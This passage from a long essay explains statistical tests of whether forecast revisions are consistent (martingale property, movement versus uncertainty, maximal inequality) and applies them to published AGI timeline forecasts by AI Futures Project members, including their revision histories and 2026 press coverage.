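If the milestone hasn't arrived after a year, only three years are left before 2030, and her probability drops to 25.9%. If it has arrived, her probability is 100%. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.905 × 25.9% + 0.095 × 100%, which is 33.0% again. The expected date also stays the same on average. It usually moves one year later, from 2036 to 2037, but there is a 9.5% chance that the milestone arrives within the year, on average about halfway through 2026, which moves the date almost ten years earlier.

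The median date starts 6.93 years away, in December 2032. It too moves back by a year if nothing happens. But when the milestone arrives early, the median falls by only about 6.4 years, compared with 9.5 for the expected date, and this isn't enough to balance the likely delay. Measured from the start of 2026, the average of her possible medians a year later is

0.905 × 7.93 + 0.095 × 0.49 = 7.22 years.

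This is about three and a half months later than her present median. She can predict this drift today, but moving her median to 7.22 years now would be a mistake, because she thinks the milestone has a 51.4% chance of arriving by then, and the chance at the median must be 50%.

### An early-or-late forecast moves the median earlier

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that current methods are enough and AGI will arrive in 2030, and a 60% chance that it needs some slow scientific advance and will arrive in 2070. Her median is 2070, because she gives only a 40% chance to arrival before then. Her expected date is 0.4 × 2030 + 0.6 × 2070 = 2054.

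Say that in 2028 she expects decisive evidence about which of the two is right. Her median will either stay at 2070 or fall to 2030. It can't go up, so its average a year later is lower than its present value:

0.4 × 2030 + 0.6 × 2070 = 2054.

The predictable fall is 16 years. The same calculation puts the average of her future expected dates at 2054, the same as her initial expected date, so the expected date does not drift.

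The evidence doesn't need to be decisive. If it were equally likely to move her credence in 2030 from 40% to 60% or to 20%, her median would have a 50% chance of falling by 40 years, while her expected date would move only to 2046 or 2062. If her credence in 2030 instead dropped from 40% to 1%, her view would change a lot but her median would stay at 2070. A reader who sees only the median could think she had panicked when it fell by 40 years, and that she had learned nothing when it stayed at 2070.

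The two examples differ in the kind of news the forecasters expect. In the first, the only news is whether the milestone has arrived, and each year without it makes the median later. In the second, the news indicates whether an early or a late scenario is correct, and the median starts in the late one. Most real AGI forecasts involve both kinds of news, so the direction a median has moved doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster made an error.

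### Most likely years, years remaining and unclear dates

In the constant-hazard example, the most likely year is always the one about to begin. At the start of 2026, the forecaster gives 9.5% to arrival in 2026, 8.6% to arrival in 2027, and steadily less to each later year. If the milestone still hasn't arrived, she will name 2027 as the most likely year next January and 2028 the January after that. Because she gives each named year less than a 10% chance, she isn't postponing a failed prediction, although it looks that way.

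As long as nothing happens, her expected wait stays at ten years, and her probability that the milestone will arrive "within ten years" stays at 63%. A constant hazard would therefore produce the often-mocked forecasts of a technology that is always ten years away, but so would a forecaster who never checked her assumptions. To distinguish the two, you would need her probabilities that the milestone will arrive by fixed years, which should fall as those years get closer.

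It can be hard to tell whether a published forecast is a mean, a median or a most likely value. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, studied nearly 4,000 answers to a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked people what they expected to be earning four months later. The answers failed the tests of rationality when treated as means or medians, but not when treated as most likely values. Forecasts of economic output by Federal Reserve staff passed only when treated as means, or something close to them. Ordinary people and those who use statistical models can therefore give different kinds of answer to the same question.

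Even professional AI forecasters can leave it unclear which figure a date represents. Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the scenario's main events followed what the group thought most likely, but that for timelines "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

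The AI Futures Project also publishes the date its computer model gives when every input has its median value. This can be far from the model's median date. Suppose AGI requires solving two problems one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking 20. The median for each problem is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But the chance that both take one year is only 36%, and the median total is 21 years. The two-year figure doesn't summarize anyone's distribution over dates, so the martingale property doesn't apply to it.

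The rule for uncertainty is looser. The variance of the arrival date, which is the average squared distance from the expected date, shouldn't grow on average as evidence comes in, but it may well grow in a particular year. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when AI will automate coding, one of the forecasters replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". The forecaster added that if progress looked slow, they might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more of the distant years.

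### Why every forecast made so far comes from a world without AGI

The averages in both worked examples include the possibility that the milestone arrives before the next forecast. A reader who compares forecasts of a milestone that hasn't arrived sees only the revisions made without an arrival, and not the revisions an arrival would have caused, which would have balanced them.

A commenter on *Is Metaculus slow to update* gives the example of people betting on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will ever come up zero. The chance is 65% at the start. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after one roll, 57% after two and 52% after three, reaching 10% after nine and zero after ten. Each figure is correct, even though the chance only falls. The upward revisions that balance this decline happen in the games where a zero does come up and the chance jumps to 100%.

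The forecaster with a constant hazard would have a similar record. If the milestone hasn't arrived, her probability that it will arrive by the start of 2030 falls from 33.0% at the start of 2026 to 25.9%, 18.1%, 9.5% and 0% at the start of each following year. Her expected date slips from 2036 to 2040 over the same period. At the start of 2026, she gives a 67% chance that the milestone won't arrive by the start of 2030 and that her forecasts will therefore change in this way.

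The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be her credence today that the milestone will arrive by some deadline, and let h be the chance she gives to its arriving before her next forecast. If q is her average credence next time, given that it hasn't arrived, then p = h + (1 − h)q, and so

q = (p − h)/(1 − h).

If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a fixed date, and a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year, her forecast for that date should therefore average 36.8% next January if AGI has not arrived. Consistency requires this fall, and an average of 40% would be an error. If she thinks the coming year has only a 1% chance, her forecast should average 39.4%, so selection can justify very little drift for someone who believes that AGI is decades away.

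Selection can also only push forecasts later, because it lowers the average probability of arrival by any given future year. It therefore can't explain why anyone's dates moved earlier before the milestone arrived. A forecaster whose credence in an early date kept rising must have received other news, been in a case like the 2030-or-2070 example, or made a mistake.

### Should beliefs move like a random walk?

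Yudkowsky described a stricter ideal in a public Facebook post. He wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends life watching others slowly update in directions that were obvious years before, and that this Bayesian's own beliefs could then be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether Metaculus users would do better to predict what their own forecast would be in three years.

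In a symmetric random walk, every step is equally likely to go up or down by the same amount. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replied that the martingale property requires much less than this symmetry. If a small revision one way is likely and a large revision the other way is possible but unlikely, a steady run of small revisions is normal.

Lewis identifies two common sources of skew, a deadline (as in the die example) and a favourite. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to be more likely to help Macron than hurt him. Lewis supposes that good news would move the forecaster to 63% and bad news to 54%. For these to average 60%, the chance of good news must be two in three. Several pieces of good news in a row would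 then be unsurprising, and the forecaster would be right to raise the estimate after each one, since none was certain in advance.

These two sources can push in opposite directions, which limits Lewis's summary that a person's current credence governs the bias in their future updates. At the start of the die game, 65% is a clear favourite, yet there is a 90% chance that the figure will fall after the next roll. The credence of someone who gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2035 could likewise be more likely to fall than rise. It will probably rise if she expects a stream of informative results before AGI arrives, but fall if she expects no useful sign until then. The likely direction may also reverse at a predictable time. Carlsmith describes someone who plans a long drive at 3 pm that has a 10% chance of falling through. Their credence in having a car accident that day should rise gradually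 until they set off, then fall as the remaining distance shrinks.

Skewness also matters for market prices. In *Follow the median*, the economist Eduard Gracia (2026) argues that rationality restricts the average path of a price, but the path people observe tends to resemble the median. When a price is skewed, these two paths can differ, so a price record that looks irrational may not be.

Consistency does not require revisions of a particular size or direction. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a credence starting at 50% and moving one point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. A commenter answered with the example of someone who gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Most of her weekly revisions would be falls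 of about a tenth of a point, but there is a 50% chance that she would make one huge jump. The two writers later agreed that the mathematics permits either pattern, and that the choice between them depends on how evidence about AI actually arrives.

Lewis also doubts that being ahead of the crowd, as Yudkowsky described, is a sign of skill. Imagine ten questions on which the crowd rightly says 90%. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all of them, and nine of the ten events happen. On those nine, the crowd will have moved towards the forecaster. Yet the crowd has the better Brier score, 0.090 against 0.098, because the forecaster's extra penalty on the one failure outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

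Lewis has the better argument about random walks, but steady drift can still be evidence that forecasters update too slowly. A reader of the essay considered whether Metaculus users update correctly or too slowly. Slow updating is a common fault in forecasters, and it produces steady drift more often than correct updating does. The reader guessed that the observed drift was twice as likely if the users were slow, but admitted making up that ratio. With that ratio, someone who began with a 50% credence that the users were slow should move to 67%. The reader still thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a random walk.

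The right ratio depends on the question. If a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 falls each year by about the amount that the formula for q predicts, the drift barely helps to distinguish a sluggish forecaster from a prompt one. A much faster fall, or a long rise, would be more informative. Over ten unrelated questions, ratios of two to one would multiply to more than a thousand to one. But AI milestones are related. A single surprising model can move a forecaster's dates for all of them at once, so ten AI forecasts that drift together may provide little more evidence than one.

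## How can a record of revisions be tested?

Economists and statisticians were testing forecast revisions long before anyone asked the question about AI. Most of their tests rest on one fact. If p is a forecaster's credence now and p′ is her next one, then

E[f · (p′ − p)] = 0

for any quantity f that she already knew when she held p. This follows from the martingale property, and each choice of f gives a different test. With f = 1, the test just asks whether the average revision is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on reasoning in AI language models, uses the model's starting credence, to see whether a model that leans one way predictably leans further after it has reasoned.

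### Using one revision to predict the next

The economist William Nordhaus used the previous revision. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions are uncorrelated with later revisions and errors. To run the test, you first collect successive forecasts of the same thing. A forecaster who estimates one year's economic growth every month, from the January of the year before, makes 24 forecasts and so 23 revisions. You then fit the line

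rₜ = a + b · rₜ₋₁ + error,

where rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ the one before. Under weak efficiency the slope b is zero. A slope of 0.3 would mean that a revision one point higher than usual tends to be followed by one that is 0.3 points higher than usual.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), Nordhaus and Durlauf had earlier studied about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus. They concluded that news entered the forecasts slowly, as if the forecasters disliked making large, rapid changes.

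Slow updating produces a positive slope. Suppose each month's news justifies some change in the forecast, unrelated to the change justified the month before, and the forecaster makes half of that change that month and half the next. Each revision then shares half its content with the previous one, and the slope is 0.5. Anyone who noticed this pattern could predict the second half of every change.

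*Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) collects slopes from later studies, some positive and some negative. The US Department of Agriculture's harvest forecasts had average slopes of 0.40 for corn and 0.21 for soybeans. A British institute's forecasts had average slopes of −0.41 for growth and −0.23 for inflation. In surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, individual forecasters' slopes for growth averaged only 0.09, while a separate study of the pooled forecasts found about 0.31. Averaging people's forecasts can therefore produce a predictable pattern that the individual forecasts mostly lack.

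Franses and colleagues show that a negative slope can come from random forecasts as well as from overreaction, which is how it is usually read. A forecaster who overreacts goes too far one month and partly retreats the next. But if a forecaster simply picks a number at random each month, an unusually high number also tends to be followed by a lower one, and the slope is −0.5. A positive slope also has several possible causes, and the slope alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Franses and colleagues also suspect that many of the published studies understated their margins of error and so rejected efficiency too often.

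The regression needs many revisions, and most forecasters publish few. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling them across events. Someone who makes four forecasts of each year's growth produces only two pairs of successive revisions per year, but twenty over ten years. An AI forecaster's revisions could be pooled across milestones in the same way, although the same piece of news may change the forecasts for all of them.

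The regression has a worse problem with AI deadlines, because it can give a large slope even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The constant-hazard forecaster's probability of arrival by the start of 2030 fell from 33.0% to 25.9%, 18.1%, 9.5% and 0%. Each fall is 1.105 times the one before, so the fitted slope is 1.105, far above any in the economic studies. The test should use p′ − q instead of p′ − p, where q is the average credence she should hold given no arrival. In her case this difference is zero every year. But calculating q requires her probability of arrival before the next forecast, which few people publish.

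### Comparing movement with learning

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. They measure how much she changes her mind by "movement", the sum of her squared revisions, and her uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is her credence. This uncertainty is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives.

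The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and p − p′ averages zero, so their product also averages zero. Adding up the revisions extends the result to the whole record. If the question is eventually settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so total movement must average p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence.

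The forecaster who watches two coin flips and reports her probability that both land heads starts at 25%, so her initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

| Result | Her credences | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Average | | 3/16 |

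The average movement is 3/16, although no single path has exactly that movement. Suppose she starts too high, at 40%, and then moves to 50% or 0% as before. Her movement averages 0.21, but her uncertainty falls by 0.24, so with enough repetitions the test would detect her error. If she starts even higher, at 50%, her average movement and her fall in uncertainty are both 0.25, and she passes. Because 2p − 1 is zero at 50%, the test can't detect any error in a revision that starts there. It detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, which produces too much movement, or away from it, which produces too little.

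The test has a practical advantage for AI forecasts, which tend to appear at irregular intervals, because the equality still holds on average when some of a consistent forecaster's intermediate credences are left out. Leaving them out lowers the movement on some paths and raises it on others. The regression on past revisions depends much more on how often the forecaster reports.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data:

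| Forecasts | Size of the record | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| The FanGraphs website's win probabilities for baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting events | 1.046 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much on average. Some people seem consistently more prone to this than others. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The betting figure fell to 1.012 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, so much of the excess in the market was probably noise.

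The baseball algorithm's forecasts moved slightly too little. It estimates a team's chances by looking up how often past teams won from the same situation. If it looks up only the current score, it discards the earlier scores, so its information sets aren't nested. It can still be well calibrated, since each lookup gives roughly the right frequency for that situation.

To compare the tests, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults. Each forecaster used a long series of moderately informative signals to judge which of two possibilities was true. The table shows the proportion of simulations in which each test detected the fault from 100 series of forecasts. A useless test would still report a fault in about 5% of simulations, the rate at which the tests should reject a faultless forecaster.

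| Fault | Average revision | Regression on the previous revision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence too little weight | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Gives new evidence too much weight | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Partly forgets earlier evidence | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Exaggerates what she already believes | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% | 6% |

The movement test did best on the first four faults, but critics of AI timelines usually have a somewhat different fault in mind, which is that people started with the wrong credence and then moved in one direction for years. The simple average of the revisions detects that fault much better than either of the more elaborate tests, but it still needed 100 series to detect it half the time.

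The last row also shows that a forecaster can fail the test without breaking Bayes' rule, since the simulated forecaster updated perfectly from a bad prior. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) makes the same point about wage expectations. The martingale property holds on average under the forecaster's own probabilities, but the evidence arrives at its actual frequencies, which may differ. A failed test therefore means that the forecaster was inconsistent, badly calibrated or unlucky, and we can't tell which from the numbers.

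### How far a credence may climb

A single dramatic rise is sometimes enough to raise suspicion. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by the end of 2030, and let c be the chance that her credence ever reaches 60%. Whenever it does, she will give the event a 60% chance from then on. So the event's overall probability today must be at least c × 60%. She has put that probability at 20%, and c can be at most one in three. In general, if she starts at p, then

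chance of ever reaching k times p ≤ 1/k.

This is the maximal inequality, the general form of the limit that Carlsmith applies to worries about AI. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) shows that the chance is exactly 1/k if the credence moves without jumps. Jumps can only lower it. For example, a forecaster at 20% who expects no warning will either go straight to 100% or drift down to zero, so her chance of ever reaching 60% is only 20%.

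If a forecaster is consistent, the chance that her credence ever rises to a given level is at most her first credence divided by that level. Someone who gave 2% to AGI by 2030 and later gave 60% made a revision that, by her first forecast, had at most a 1-in-30 chance. That is decent evidence that her first figure was wrong or that she has since overreacted. A rise from 20% to 60% is weak evidence, because a consistent forecaster could make it up to a third of the time. When a credence falls, the same limit applies to the probability that the milestone won't arrive in time.

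The test misses a lot. A credence can't exceed 100%, so anyone who starts above 5% can't multiply it by twenty and therefore can't fail at the 5% level that researchers commonly use. The test also takes no account of the path, so it misses a climb from 40% to 75% in small, entirely predictable steps, which multiplies the credence by less than two.

Large swings happen to consistent forecasters more often than people might expect. In the 2023 Super Bowl, ESPN's model gave the Philadelphia Eagles a 78.4% chance of winning early in the third quarter, and they lost. By Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's formula for evenly matched teams, the eventual loser should reach that level in about 28% of games. Their formula for events that don't happen applies to AI forecasts too. If 2030 passes without AGI, a consistent forecaster who started at 30% has up to a 29% chance of having reached 60% at some point,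 so a 60% forecast wouldn't by itself show that the forecaster had overreacted.

Picking the most striking cases out of many also creates false alarms. During the contest for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, checked this against betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if its candidate wins, and you buy one for each candidate whose price reaches $20. Exactly one candidate wins, so you collect $100. If the prices are fair, you should expect to spend the same amount, which buys five tickets. Five candidates did reach $20. At a threshold of about $17, the expected number was six and the actual number was nine.

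Aldous used a similar bet to check whether prices reversed too often. The bettor buys each ticket at $20, sells it if the price falls to $10, and buys it again if the price returns to $20. Each sale loses $10, and the winning ticket gains $80. Fair prices therefore imply an average of eight falls from $20 to $10 across all the candidates, and there were seven. This check can catch a forecaster who swings repeatedly between optimism and pessimism without ever setting a record high. Both checks suggest that reviewers of AI forecasts should choose which forecasters and questions to examine before looking at who moved furthest.

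### Can a forecast move too little?

Thomas Kwa's calculation that a credence starting at 50% needs about 2,500 one-point steps to reach certainty, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, follows from the movement result. Initial uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so movement must average 0.25 by the time the question is settled. A one-point step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, and 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500. For a start at p and steps of size s, the average number is

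p(1 − p)/s².

A forecast that moves in one-point steps takes an average of 1,600 steps to reach 0% or 100% from 20%, and 99 steps from 1%. These averages can be misleading, because a forecast at 1% has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, and a few extremely long paths raise the average to 99.

If the formula applied to a real forecaster, it could show that she revises her forecasts too little. Someone who expects evidence to arrive gradually, but hasn't revised her forecast for a year, may not have been paying attention.

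But beliefs don't have to move in even steps, as the commenter's example of one huge jump showed. With ten-point steps, the average number of steps is only 25, because each contributes a hundred times as much movement as a one-point step. A single jump from 50% to 100% contributes the whole 0.25. Kwa replied that the argument doesn't need perfectly even steps. The stock market, for example, has rare crashes but also moves by 1% in many ordinary weeks. That is true of stocks, but it supports Kwa's argument only if a good share of what the forecaster will learn about AI also comes in small pieces.

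Augenblick and Rabin prove that a single record can't overcome the objection. They imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and whose chance of a gaffe is the same each day. Suppose he has a 50% chance of lasting 100 days without one. If he does, an observer's credence in his victory rises from 50% to 100% in 100 small steps, with a total movement of about 0.0026, or roughly a hundredth of the average. The observer had a 50% chance of producing that record. If the same 50% chance is spread over more days, the movement can be made arbitrarily small without making the record any less likely.

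A forecast of AI by a deadline can have this form, with every uneventful week slightly raising the chance that the deadline will pass without the milestone being reached. So a record of only small revisions on one milestone isn't evidence of stubbornness. Growing confidence with hardly any movement is suspicious when it appears across many unrelated questions. The politician's observer couldn't keep up that pattern across many candidates, because about half of them would make a gaffe and her forecast would fall sharply.

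### Overreaction, underreaction and noise

The studies so far seem to disagree. Nordhaus found that forecasters revised their forecasts too slowly, while the geopolitical volunteers revised theirs too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) may explain part of the difference. People can usually tell which direction news points, but not how strong it is. If they therefore treat all news as moderately strong, they will overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

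In the simplest experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated the chance that it came from each. People adjusted their estimates too little when the decks were very different and too much when they were nearly the same, treating the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was. In a working-paper version, the switch from overreaction to underreaction came at cards that should move an estimate from 50% to about 64%. Basketball fans estimating a team's chances likewise overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence about the result, and underreacted in the fourth.

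The researchers then used the movement test on markets, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In about 20 years of data on S&P 500 share index options, the beliefs implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, but too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. Sports betting showed a broadly similar reversal.

If forecasters of AI behave like this, they will overreact to the weekly flow of product launches and benchmark scores, and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds. A test of the whole record could miss both errors because they could cancel out. Testing large and small news separately would avoid this, as long as someone classified the news before seeing how the forecasters responded. But the pattern may not apply to AI forecasts. Augenblick and colleagues warn that it need not hold when people ignore weak news completely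 or disagree about which way it should move their beliefs, and people do disagree about what many AI results imply.

Noise in the answers can look like overreaction. Suppose a person's real credences are consistent, but each reported figure has a random error with variance σ². The difference between two reports then contains two errors, which add 2σ² to the movement at every step. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies these tests to AI agents, explains that successive changes share one of these errors, with opposite signs. An answer that is too high by chance therefore creates a false rise followed by a false fall.

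Noise adds to measured movement with every report. If someone reports her credence every month with a typical error of five points, noise adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 each time, or 0.30 over five years. That is more than the average total movement of a consistent forecaster who started at 50%, which is 0.25. The same noise lowers the slope in Nordhaus's regression, so it can hide slow updating there while making her appear to overreact in the movement test.

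Brown and Chan found an extreme case in a US survey that asked people every four months about the best wage offer they might receive. Movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that reporting error can't plausibly account for all of that, but it's also hard to believe that people's beliefs really moved five times as much as they should have. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain the geopolitical volunteers' 20% excess only if errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for credences near 50%, which they thought implausibly large. The noise would be even larger in a survey that polls different people each time.

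### A series of expected dates

All of this works for credences because they must lie between 0% and 100%, but most people who forecast AI publish dates, which have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, there is some situation in which a perfectly consistent forecaster would almost certainly produce it.

Suppose a forecaster's expected date for AGI is 2060. She thinks there is a 99% chance that the coming year's news will bring it forward by two years, to 2058. There is also a 1% chance that researchers will discover some deep obstacle, which would move it to 2258. These average out to her present date:

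0.99 × 2058 + 0.01 × 2258 = 2060.

If she faces the same kind of gamble each year, she has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of bringing her date forward five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050. She can announce this in advance. A reader who saw only the dates would see her move in the same direction by the same amount every year, and would surely accuse her of refusing to learn, even though she had been consistent throughout.

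A series of expected dates alone therefore can't prove inconsistency, however steadily or wildly it moves. This also weakens Nordhaus's regression when the forecasts are values instead of probabilities. The problem is tolerable for growth or inflation, because economists forecast them every year and the rare large surprises eventually appear in the data, but such surprises may never appear in the data for AGI.

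The forecaster can solve this problem by publishing more information. If she also publishes the variance of her date, the average squared movement in her expected date must equal the average fall in the variance. If she caps her dates at 2100, her squared movement is limited even if she doesn't publish the variance. In 2026, with an expected date of 2060, her total squared movement can average at most (2100 − 2060) × (2060 − 2026) = 1,360, equivalent to about fourteen ten-year revisions. With this cap, the woman in the example couldn't have used 2258 to balance her steady slide.

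The most useful method is to convert the forecaster's distribution over dates into probabilities that the milestone will arrive by fixed years. Foster and Stine do this by choosing a threshold and following the probability that the outcome falls below it. If the initial probability is π, total squared movement should average π(1 − π) by the time the question is settled. A year to which she first gave 20% or 80% would be a better threshold than her median year, because the movement test can't detect errors when her credence starts at 50%. Tests using several years aren't independent, because one piece of news will move all of the probabilities together.

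### One milestone has only one history

In the comments on *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, readers argued over whether anyone can test a series of election forecasts for the martingale property. One said that the test is impossible, because there is only one election and the property belongs to the forecaster's model, not to the numbers it produces. Another replied that a forecast which jumped from 1% to 99% and back every few days might be a martingale according to its own model, but would show that the model didn't fit the world.

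The second reader is right about extreme cases, and the limits on movement show how extreme they have to be. For a credence that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Someone who revises by ten points each time would need about 270 revisions to exceed that. Augenblick and Rabin suspect that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take more than 130 ten-point revisions. Hardly anyone has published that many forecasts of one AI milestone.

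Collecting more frequent data doesn't necessarily help. If the politician's observer reports every hour instead of every day, she produces thousands of tiny rises in a row. A standard statistical test would count each rise as separate evidence and almost certainly reject the hypothesis that she is consistent, although she made no error. To prevent this, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. A settled question that started at 50% contributes 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about twelve such questions, all unrelated. Forecasts of AGI by 2030 supply only one question, which hasn't been settled.

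Nor does it help much to add more forecasters. If a surprising model causes a thousand people to raise their credence in AGI by 2030, that is one surprise and not a thousand errors. When the revisions of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their mean is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of one half, a thousand forecasters are worth about two. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in the geopolitical data by grouping their margins of error by event as well as by person. They had 291 events to work with. Forecasts of a single AI milestone, however many people make them, form one group.

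Published dates alone are usually not enough to prove that one person's AI timeline was inconsistent. Notes from the time could prove it if they show that the forecaster already expected the news that later led her to change her forecast.

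## What do the revisions of individual AI forecasters show?

The AI Futures Project has published median forecasts of when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018, for two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and has included the source statements for most of these medians. The group defines AGI as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older figures were forecasts of other events, and the group later inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from probabilities he had given at the time.

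| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 (inferred) | 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 (inferred) | The same credence, raised to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Later recollection |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | Several statements, one of them about automating remote jobs |
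| February 2025 | 2028 | Statement at the time |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Statement at the time |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Statement at the time |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published forecast |

Lifland's record begins later, and he gives a reason for most of the changes.

| Date | Lifland's median | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 (recalled later) | Roughly agreed with another forecaster's published view |
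| July 2022 | About 2050 | Had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Has forgotten, but probably faster progress than expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a computer model, and better test scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Further model results |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
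| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Published forecast |

Kokotajlo's two biggest revisions, of 20 years each, depend on medians he never published. The credence he recorded on Metaculus for 2040 rose from 30% to 40%, which looks much less dramatic than a 20-year shift. Similarly, in Lifland's first revision, his median moved from 2060 to 2050 while his credence in arrival by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

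The reasons for a revision are more useful than the dates for judging whether the forecaster could have seen it coming. A consistent forecaster should respond to a surprise like the benchmark scores of 2022. Lifland's move from 2038 to 2035 is harder to classify. In 2021 he had been discounting the views of people who work on AI safety because he thought the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. If they later gave him good arguments he hadn't heard, he learned something, but if he just picked up their views from being around them, he could have expected the shift in advance.

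Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 is similarly ambiguous. He credited an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. But he added that the argument probably convinced him because a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions.

### The press reports of January 2026

In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but they compared a most likely year with a median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They explained in a note added that November that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Comparing 2027 with a new median would therefore show a delay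 even if nobody had changed their mind.

The newspapers also mixed up Kokotajlo and Lifland. They took the new date from the group's computer model, which used Lifland's inputs by default on the group's website. Lifland's AGI median was about four years later than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years. Some later articles still say that he moved from 2027 to 2034. The group accepts that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

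### Earlier again in 2026

The group's AI Futures Model forecasts when the automated coder, a milestone that should come before AGI, will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The first version, from December 2025, based its prediction on measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need.

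| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

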